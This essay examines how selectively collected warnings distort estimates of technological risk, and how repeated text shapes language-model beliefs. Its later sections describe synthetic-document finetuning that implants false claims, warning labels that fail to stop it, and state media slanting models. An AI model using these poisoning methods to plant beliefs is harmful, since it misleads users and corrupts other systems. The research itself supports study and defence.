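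Statisticians have long dealt with this problem because they sometimes select cases by outcome on purpose. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, consider events such as wars and epidemiological infections, where non-events can outnumber events by dozens or thousands to one. It makes sense to collect data on all of the wars and only some of the quiet years, then correct for the imbalance. To make this correction in Zelig, a statistics package that includes their method, the user must supply the true share of events in the population, or a lower and an upper bound on it. Otherwise the package makes no correction for selection, because the share can't be worked out from the selected data. Someone studying wars can usually look up the share elsewhere, but for warnings about technology, the share is what the reader is trying to find out.

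Some information survives selection. Suppose scientists issued 60% of all true warnings and 30% of all false alarms. A collector who favours false alarms, but picks at random within each group, will roughly preserve both percentages. The reader could then learn that scientists' warnings are more likely to come true than other people's, but not how often either kind does. But real collectors probably don't pick at random within each group. Someone looking for foolish fears would choose a bishop's alarm about bicycles over a toxicologist's cautious but mistaken memo, which would also distort the comparison between scientists and everyone else.

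### What a selected fact is worth

The formula assumes that the collector has a fixed preference for certain cases. More broadly, a reader should consider both the reported fact and the rule used to select it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the arguer with the diamond box, at Read the Sequences, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The reader must then judge how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

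Each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The same report of the same flips gives a different probability if the speaker chose them after seeing the results. If the speaker announces three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three, the listener learns only that the ten flips included at least three heads. That was quite likely with either coin, so the probability is about 59%. If the speaker always announces every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability drops to about 6%.

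What we can learn from a true anecdote about a foolish fear also depends on how it was chosen. It would be decent evidence that such fears were common if someone had drawn it at random from an archive of old warnings, but it shows little more than that at least one such fear existed if someone searched two centuries of newspapers for the funniest example.

Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows a dispute well has probably met the best points on both sides, and a fact remains true even when an opponent brings it up. Selected evidence is most misleading for a newcomer who has heard only one side.

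The essay also describes the theory behind courts, that it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. With a motivated lawyer on each side, someone has a reason to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. A base rate, however, has many possible values and depends on a count. Two lawyers might present all the evidence on whether one pesticide is dangerous, but two collectors of past warnings, as in the table above, could leave the reader with an estimate of 9% or 75%.

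Readers have some sense that one-sided evidence may have been selected. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) showed 571 people short imaginary articles that reported the views of two or three interviewees about climate change or a political candidate. Readers most often called an article's author biased when all the interviewees agreed, and impartial when one dissented.

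This makes it easy to look fairer than one is. In a companion experiment, 566 people played the journalist and chose up to three interviewees from a group of 5, 10 or 15. In each group, one interviewee was 4% confident of a claim and the rest were between 90% and 96% confident. Most people included the dissenter, and they did so as often with groups of 15 as with groups of 5. Average confidence in the group of 15 was 87%. Three interviewees average about 63% with the dissenter and 93% without, so leaving the dissenter out gives a figure closer to the group's average. Perfors and colleagues suspect that people were protecting their reputations, though the experiment didn't establish their reasons. Similarly, a collector of false alarms could look more balanced by adding one famous true warning to a list of 50, even though only 2% of the warnings on the list would then be true.

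### When silence is informative

What someone leaves out when trying to persuade can also be evidence. In the comments on the diamond-box essay at LessWrong, Yudkowsky says a listener's belief should start at 50%, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more points to come. Another commenter added that weak points count against the arguer even earlier, since people usually lead with their best material, and Yudkowsky agreed.

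Economists have worked out a stronger version. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product's quality and can report or conceal any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more the buyer orders and the larger the salesman's commission. In this model, even salesmen with poor products end up disclosing everything that matters.

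For example, if products have grades from 1 to 10 and every salesman knows his product's grade, a salesman with a 10 will announce it. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has a 9 or worse, so a salesman with a 9 does better to announce it than to be grouped with the lower grades. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down. Only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers take silence to mean a 1.

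Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. But a sensible buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either.

This would be very convenient if it applied to collections. If a critic of regulation, with every reason to find needless bans, published only three, readers could conclude that there were hardly any others. Similarly, the first *Late lessons* report asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions and got no suitable ones. Should readers have concluded that there were none?

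The argument works only if the buyer knows that the seller has the data. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Without that, a seller may be silent because he has no data. Suppose half of all products are good, sellers have test results 80% of the time, and they reveal only good results. A silent seller then has a good product with a probability of about 17%, so silence is fairly strong evidence that the product is bad. If sellers have test results only 10% of the time, the probability is about 47%, and silence is almost no evidence. The industry representatives resemble the sellers who seldom have results. They may not have known of any well-documented cases, or may not have thought it worth the trouble to write one up for a hostile report, so their silence is weak evidence that such cases were rare.

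Silence also stops being informative when disclosure is expensive or when the reader doesn't notice that anything is missing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an arguer secretly hired by the other side could make a weak case on purpose, which would mislead a listener who treated weak arguments as evidence against the conclusion.

Books have limited space, and Milgrom also covers a limit of this kind. If the buyer can take in only a fixed number of items, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that every unreported item is no better than the weakest reported one. This makes the weakest entries the useful ones to check in a list of the "greatest" scares or disasters. If even the weakest case on a list of 30 is strong, there may be many more nearly as good. If several are poor, the collector was probably running out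 of strong cases.

Only two of the 28 cases that Hansen and Tickner took from the American Council on Science and Health's book turned out to be regulatory false positives. This suggests that clear cases of governments acting against imaginary risks were fairly scarce, or at least hard to find. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Council was collecting unfounded scares, many of which never led to a regulation.

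None of these inferences gives a base rate unless the reader also knows how many cases the collector examined before choosing. Thirty good examples out of 40 cases would be strong evidence that such cases are common, but thirty out of 40,000 would be almost no evidence of that. A collector could fix much of the problem by reporting the number of cases examined.

### How hard the full calculation is

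The coin example was easy to analyze because there were only three possible rules for reporting flips, but a real speaker could be following any of a vast number of rules. Abram Demski argues in the LessWrong essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no computer could carry out a full Bayesian treatment.

The argument concerns a listener and a speaker who chooses which true things to say. The listener should meet three conditions that seem modest. It should give a nonzero probability to every speaker whose statements a computer program could generate, accept whatever the speaker says as true, and never give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one.

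In outline, Demski's proof considers the possibility that the speaker is listing the theorems of arithmetic one by one. The speaker would then eventually state every theorem and never say anything false, so under that supposition the listener must already give every theorem a probability of one and its negation a probability of zero. A program that could compute these probabilities could separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the disprovable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. The difficulty arises even though the speaker is following a simple mechanical rule and the next statement might be easy to predict.

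This probably doesn't undermine the selection formula, which requires much less. Somebody estimating how often warnings come true can assume that the collector acts like a sieve, put a range on the inclusion ratio and accept a range for the answer. They don't need a probability for every mathematical statement or a theory of every possible speaker. In Demski's terms, this approach gives up the first condition by considering only a narrow family of speakers.

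The economist Robin Hanson made a similarly practical suggestion in the comments on Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay, which was to find out which filters doctors, lawyers, parents, teachers and others typically apply, and so how much weight their testimony deserves. A reader can learn that campaigners usually leave out the cases they lost without solving the general problem. The risk of simplifying is that the calculated range can exclude the true rate if a collector does something the reader didn't allow for, such as selecting by both outcome and entertainment value.

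### Catastrophes that leave no record

The record of catastrophes is incomplete even if nobody selects the evidence, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. This is an observer selection effect, in which whether anyone exists to look at the data depends on what happened.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that selection makes the past look safer than it was, because only survivors can look back at it. Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some long period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in only 5 of the 50 that do. Of the 55 worlds with survivors, 5 have an eruption in their past, or about 9%. The real chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

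The same selection formula applies here, with the chance of survival as the inclusion ratio. A world with an eruption is a tenth as likely to have observers as a world without one. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the distortion grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for an event certain to wipe out humanity.

They apply this to natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, where estimates depend on evidence left on Earth. They argue that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that landed in the past million years, because the impact would have left nobody to find it. One remedy is to use evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as a count of the asteroids now near Earth.

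Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the argument goes wrong by ignoring the evidence that survival provides. If eruptions were frequent and usually deadly, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly cancels the supposed bias.

Suppose geologists find ten eruptions over 1,000 generations, and life had a 10% chance of surviving each. The probability of this record is the chance of ten eruptions in 1,000 generations multiplied by the chance of surviving all ten. The chance of surviving all ten is one in ten billion whatever the eruption rate, so it gives no reason to prefer one rate over another. The best estimate is therefore ten in 1,000, or 1%. Using the selection formula to correct for the shadow would raise the estimate to about 9%, which Thomas would consider a mistake.

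Thomas's example of a diet study suggests why the formula works for collections of warnings but fails here. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, since the researcher would have found ten such people whatever the diet did. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Someone collecting foolish fears for a book is like the researcher who seeks out centenarians, because they keep searching until the book is full. Humanity is more like the young people, provided that nobody searched through planets to find one with survivors.

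The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the anthropic shadow can survive if there are so many inhabited planets that some survivors are bound to exist, and if people reason as though they were picked at random from all observers at the same point in their planet's history. It argues that this comparison group is too arbitrary to rely on, partly because it is unclear what "the same point" means for aliens.

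The same essay makes a good argument that survivors can learn something from surviving. Suppose there are two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, plays Russian roulette and lives, then must play a second round with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about one time in 1,000. If surviving the first round taught players nothing, keeping the gun would be no better than switching.

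Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for hazards whose rate has stayed roughly constant. New technologies rarely meet that condition, and their records are short. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, a complete list of 30 failed warnings of human extinction would rule out only a risk above about 10% per warning, and only if all 30 carried the same risk.

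## How repeated claims become model beliefs

A person who knows that a list is one-sided can try to correct for it, but pretraining has no such step. It adjusts the model only to reduce a total penalty called the loss. Each word fragment in the corpus adds to the loss the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A fragment given a probability of 99% adds 0.01, and one given 1% adds 4.6.

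Suppose many passages in a corpus describe an old warning and then call it either "groundless" or "right", and let f be the share that call it groundless. If the model gives "groundless" a probability of q and "right" the rest, its average loss on that word is

−f ln q − (1−f) ln(1−q),

which is lowest when q equals f. The model does best by matching the proportions in the text. Take the earlier example of a collection in which selection cut Mazur's 58% of true warnings to about 6%, leaving 94% false alarms. If all the passages came from this collection, a model that gave "groundless" a probability of 94% would have an average loss of 0.23. A model that gave the historical share of 42% would have a loss of 0.85, so training would push it away from the right answer.

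A warning that nobody wrote about isn't in the training data, so it can't correct the model's estimate. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that learn from captioned images. People who caption a photo rarely mention what happened before or after it, and only about 0.2% of the data helps a model learn to reason about time. A larger set of captions written in the same way would have the same gap.

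This account is slightly too simple, because a model predicts each word from all the text before it. It can learn that "groundless" is likely on a site that makes fun of old fears and unlikely in a report on industrial poisons. But both rates come from selected cases. When a user asks a neutral question, the answer probably depends on which kind of text the question resembles and on how post-training changed the way the model answers.

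True statements may have an advantage in training when they fit together better than false ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. A model that copied the frequencies in the text would have given it 50%. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the advantage disappeared, and models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters stayed within one point of 50%.

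When the errors were consistent like these, the models mostly followed frequency. They preferred the false system in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. They slightly preferred the truth to one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger. Still, a collection of foolish fears resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. Its entries are accurate and all support the same lesson, so training has no inconsistency to filter out.

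### Repetition in new words

A model rarely learns much from a single mention. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, roughly following the logarithm of the count. An anecdote's first few hundred retellings should therefore affect a model much more than the next few hundred.

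*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in continued pretraining, which is further text-prediction training of a finished model. How often a person or place appeared was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned new facts about it, and no model learned anything about some of the rare ones. A falling loss also did not guarantee learning. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on the same documents 100 times, the loss fell and levelled off, but recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

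The wording of repeated claims also matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases raised a model's memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, though it also notes that studies disagree about the benefit of paraphrasing. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), some models were trained repeatedly on one sentence in two formats, while others were trained on restatements, questions with answers, and implications of the same fact. The first group could often produce roughly the right answer but did worse under strict marking. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which facts faded during training unless they kept reappearing in the text. A story that journalists retell every few months in new words provides much the same variety and repetition.

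Deduplication leaves such retellings in the corpus because it compares wording. After removing exact copies, the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks each remaining document into short overlapping runs of tokens and groups documents that share many of them. Within each group, it then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into another. Two retellings of the cranberry scare, "Americans panicked over weedkiller on cranberries in 1959" and "a chemical scare hit the 1959 cranberry crop", share no two consecutive words, so this procedure would treat them as unrelated.

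Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the Olmo 3 training data for items that matched problems from two programming tests in content but not wording, then ran the filters developers use to keep test problems out of training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. One that combined the grouping step described above with a search for shared runs of 13 tokens removed at most 0.09%. Nobody seems to have run the same test on retold anecdotes, but the filters would compare wording there too. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that heavily deduplicated corpora still contain paraphrased templates and pages that repeat each other's content.

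Deduplication therefore tends to remove near-copies, which teach a model least, and to leave reworded versions of a claim, which teach it most. Even exact copying may still affect the training data after deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, keeps one document from each cluster of near-copies but later repeats some documents under a scheme that takes duplication into account.

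### Implanting a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning shows how far a set of documents can change what a model appears to believe. Researchers train a finished model on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

For each claim, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned that description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the Llama model to predict the text, as in pretraining. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

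| Grade | Example of a false claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Held, and looked like real knowledge inside the model |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Held, and three of five claims tested looked like real knowledge |
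| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held, but a strict probe could detect it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Brittle under challenge, and a strict probe could detect it |

To test whether the models applied the implanted claims more generally, the team gave them tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. One model had learned from its documents that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hard the ovens work. Another model had learned an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. It built the theory into its design when asked to repair a trading algorithm, and cited the invented researcher behind it. Apart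 from the egregious claims, the implanted claims usually carried over to practical tasks like these. The documents were all in English, but the models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

In one robustness test, the prompt included a statement that the model had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models kept affirming most claims in both tests, often defending them with details from their training documents. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

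Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine the models' internal representations. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. They then built a stricter probe that looked for any pattern separating implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that were detected, since the probe may have responded to something odd about the synthetic documents.

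The best predictor of whether a model came to believe a false claim was the probability it gave the claim before training, which explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though egregious claims needed more. When the team fixed the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, using more prompts hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on tests where the model had to reason from the claim.

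Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much wider gap between models' answers and their decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, they trained eight models on false documents about capital cities and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same knowledge, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true documents. Differences in document variety may explain part of the contrast with Slocum's results, but the tasks also differed.

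Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Even when the models no longer repeated the posts' inflated number, they still said police had arrested people for arson. A further test varied the number and the wording separately, and the misleading wording produced claims of arrests even when the number stayed at 24. How a collection describes its cases could therefore matter as much as the facts it gives, and fact-checking a date or a figure would not remove that effect.

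These experiments all use narrow finetuning, which trains a finished model on a large amount of text about one subject. In ordinary training, a real collection and its retellings are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Slocum's models tended to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong, until the team mixed in ordinary web text and added a special marker to the documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, weakens the traces that finetuning leaves in a model's activations, but also affects how far the model adopts the false claim. The experiments are good evidence that documents can implant a belief, but not that any particular collection has done so.

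### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested warning labels by putting a notice at the top of every document stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A stronger version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised from the notice that they were not. Either this ability played no part in training or it did not stop the models from coming to believe the claims.

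In one variation, the team prevented belief by training a model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that labelled the claims as false but told the model to pretend they were true. When the team removed the instruction, the model stopped asserting the claims. They think training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem under the name negation neglect. Models' belief in the false claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that flagged the claims as false. Without the flags it rose to 92.4%, so the flags reduced the increase by less than four points. Models mostly learned a negation when it was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "cranberries did not cause cancer". Corrections that addressed the specific claim helped only partly.

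These results suggest that training a model on an archive that reprints old warnings to mock them could make the model slightly more inclined to believe those warnings, such as that bicycles damage the face or that novels ruin the mind. The warning usually appears in full, in the words of someone who believed it, while the mockery is in a headline, a caption or the name of the site, which is roughly where the ineffective flags were. This is an inference, and nobody has tested it on a real archive.

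The effect is probably small for famous cases. A corpus contains a vast amount of ordinary text about bicycles, so the old fears about them would be egregious claims for a modern model, and the notices did weaken claims of that kind. A warning about a forgotten food additive seems more likely to become a model belief, because less text contradicts it.

The mockery could also have its intended effect on a model's view of warnings in general. The model might absorb the individual warning while learning from the surrounding commentary that such warnings are silly. It would then raise its estimate of the risk from one old hazard and lower its estimates for new hazards. Someone testing for a skew would have to ask about both the old hazard and new ones.

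A model trained on enough Victorian newspapers might pick up their alarm about machinery along with their vocabulary. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

### When documents disagree

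A real corpus contains both collections, as well as a lot of text by people who have read neither. Earlier work offered two accounts of how training resolves conflicting claims. Kang and Choi (2023) proposed that models adopt the claim mentioned more often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggested that models may learn to rely more on documents that look trustworthy.

More recent evidence suggests that frequency matters more than the source's reputation, though the question isn't settled. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular. The source made no difference to how strongly the models adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with plain language did lower belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. In this experiment,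 all the new documents agreed with each other and conflicted only with what the model had learned earlier. Reputation might matter more when two sets of documents contradict each other during the same training run.

A model may also have trouble telling who wrote what. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers generally pretrain models on documents with no record of their source, so a model must distinguish sources mainly by style. Researchers have trained some small experimental models with web addresses attached to the documents. Without such information, an accurate toxicology review and a fluent imitation of one can look much the same. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that even when a prompt names the sources, repetition can reverse a model's preference for credible ones.

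If this holds for technological risk, the European Environment Agency's standing would add little to the influence of its case studies in training. Their influence would depend mainly on how many people retell them and in how many ways. A blogger's third-hand version of the asbestos story could contribute about as much as the chapter it came from.

A model can retain a claim even after learning one that contradicts it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on false versions of a set of facts, some of which it already knew. They then tested it with differently worded questions about each fact. For 12.2% of the facts it had known, the model gave only the correct answer, and for 29.1% it gave only the new, false one. For another 37.2% it gave both, depending on the wording, and for the rest it gave neither. A model trained on stories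 of both foolish fears and ignored warnings may similarly have no settled estimate of a technology's risk. It could give a low number when a question sounds like a technology column and a high one when it sounds like a public health report.

### Whether an implanted claim spreads

Someone who becomes convinced that the fear of electric wires was foolish may grow more doubtful about other fears. If models generalise in this way, a few well-known cases could shift their estimates for a whole class of risks. The evidence is mixed. After Slocum's model learned the false law of gravity, it also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars, quite a distant consequence of that law.

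An experimenter used probes to look for this kind of spread in two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The implanted claims were false instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location. For each claim, the experimenter assembled 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. The probe scored every statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true) before and after training.

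The cake claim's score rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. Scores for related statements rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one. Scores for statements related to the mathematical claim rose by 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one, while scores for those related to the dwarf planet claim rose by 0.05 in the smaller model and fell by 0.06 in the larger one. The smaller model's scores for unrelated statements also changed, so some of the apparent spread to related statements in that model may have been a general shift in its scores.

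Statements that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, although noisy scores would produce some of that pattern anyway. Training on the false claims also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements, by an average of 0.15 in the larger model. Training on ordinary maths problems narrowed it by 0.13, however, so the falsehood of the claims may not have been the cause. With only three claims and two small models, the experiment shows that spread can happen, but not how far a belief about one hazard would affect beliefs about others.

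### From single facts to a base rate

These experiments implant one claim at a time, using documents that state or presuppose it thousands of times. The base rate at which warnings prove correct is harder to learn because a model would have to infer it from accounts of many separate episodes, most of which never mention the rate. *Layer of Truth* (2025) sets out a design that varies the share of false documents from 10% to 100%. This changes how often the model sees a false version of an individual fact, but not the share of cases in a class that turned out a certain way.

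The closest experiment is in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). Researchers trained two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the results of individual coin flips. No document gave the coin's bias, but the models later had to choose the probability of heads from several options. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin generally gave the answer 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

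A model can thus infer a rate from scattered examples even if the rate is never stated. But every flip was labeled with the coin's name, so the model could identify which examples belonged together. In another task from the same work, the models had to infer that two unnamed mathematical functions had produced their training examples, and they did better than chance but poorly overall. Warnings about elevators, food additives and nuclear reactors have no common label, so a model might never group them together. Today's models are much more capable and may well do better at this, but the coin experiment doesn't show that they would.

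Retelling adds a problem that the coin experiment did not have, because the training loss counts each retelling of an episode separately. If writers tell the story of one foolish fear 500 times and of each of 20 sound warnings five times, the corpus contains 500 passages about a false alarm and 100 about true ones. A reader who recognised the repeats would count one false alarm in 21 cases, or about 5%, while a model that treated each passage as a separate case would put false alarms at 83%. Nobody has tested which estimate a language model would come closer to, and the answer may depend on how recognisable the episode is.

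A model might also learn a base rate without counting cases, because advocates often state the lesson outright. They write that people always panic about new technology, or that officials always ignore early warnings. Each of these is a single claim repeated in varied words, which makes it much closer to what the implanting experiments tested than the underlying cases are. Such claims are also plausible and hard to refute from general knowledge, like the ones that held best for Slocum and colleagues. If collections do skew a model's estimates, these slogans may well contribute more to the skew than the case histories, though that too is an untested inference.

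## Experiments that trained models on one-sided text

Governments that control the press repeat slogans on a scale no campaign group can match. If repetition across many documents can slant a model, state media should be one of the easiest places to see it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies of this effect, five of them about China. It is the strongest evidence so far that an institution can slant models it neither builds nor regulates.

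### Chinese state media

The first study measured how much state-coordinated text reaches the open web data that developers train on. The researchers took about 530,000 newspaper articles that appear to follow central government scripts, and about 200,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Human readers usually judged that one text in a matched pair was copied from the other, or that both were copied from a common source.

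About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus, matched state text. The rate was between 3.28% and 23.98% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and close to the overall rate among documents about soccer and the weather. Pages from Chinese Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the corpus, so the matches outnumbered them by about 41 to one. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts any page that copies part of a state article, but only the Wikipedia pages that Wikipedia itself hosts. When the team ran the same text matching on Wikipedia articles, matches to state text were still 12 times as common.

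Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so the state's wording seems to have spread mostly through other sites. Deduplication of CulturaX had not removed these pages. The wording probably appears in more documents than were counted, because the matching misses most paraphrases.

The second study tested whether commercial models, whose training data is secret, had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The team gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each 20-word phrase, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

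In the third study, researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, or ordinary web pages. Each version was trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, then briefly fine-tuned on the same mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained without the added Chinese text.

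The model trained on scripted news saw 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, and then gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets had the same effect, but a weaker one. For example, the original model and the one trained on web pages said that China is an autocracy. The model trained on unscripted news said that it is not and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

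The unscripted news is the important control. If scripted news had only been shown to have a larger effect than random web pages, the reason might have been that it was news, or that it was about politics. The team therefore matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, which largely rules out those explanations and leaves the wording and emphasis that officials chose. The match is rough, because the topics were as broad as "local politics". The comparison is also demanding, because the government controls the unscripted articles too. Independent reports on the same events would show how much the whole system of control contributes, but the experiment had none. Random web pages can't replace them, because censorship removes critical writing from the web as well.

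The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The team trained the model on the Chinese text last, and later text tends to influence a model more. The slant weakened when the team translated the instruction examples into Chinese. The main findings held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

### From one country to 37

To look for the same slant in commercial models, the team asked each question in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that raters could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a similar test with a model as the judge, larger models showed more of the slant, with 88.2%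 for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. Models tended to describe a country's leaders and institutions more favourably in the local language than in English if its press was less free. For countries with the freest press, they showed little difference or were slightly more critical in the local language. The trend did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China instead, so it does not come from some languages being more polite. On the project's website, Waight and colleagues have since replicated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication.

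The comparison between countries is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ in other ways that could affect a model, such as how much their citizens write online and how openly they criticise anyone. The Llama experiment shows that state text can slant a model, and the audits found the expected slant in commercial models. Nobody has retrained a commercial model without the state text to see whether the slant disappears.

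Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. Collections of old warnings fit this description poorly. Their slogans are consistent enough, but the collections are small, and most of the well-known ones are in English, where they compete with a vast amount of other text. A Latvian campaign about a local pesticide might fit better. The team also ran a small study of vaccination schedules across more than 59 countries, which suggests that public health bodies can influence models in a similar way. Vaccination schedules are closer to technological risk than a government's reputation is, but they are facts rather than estimates of danger.

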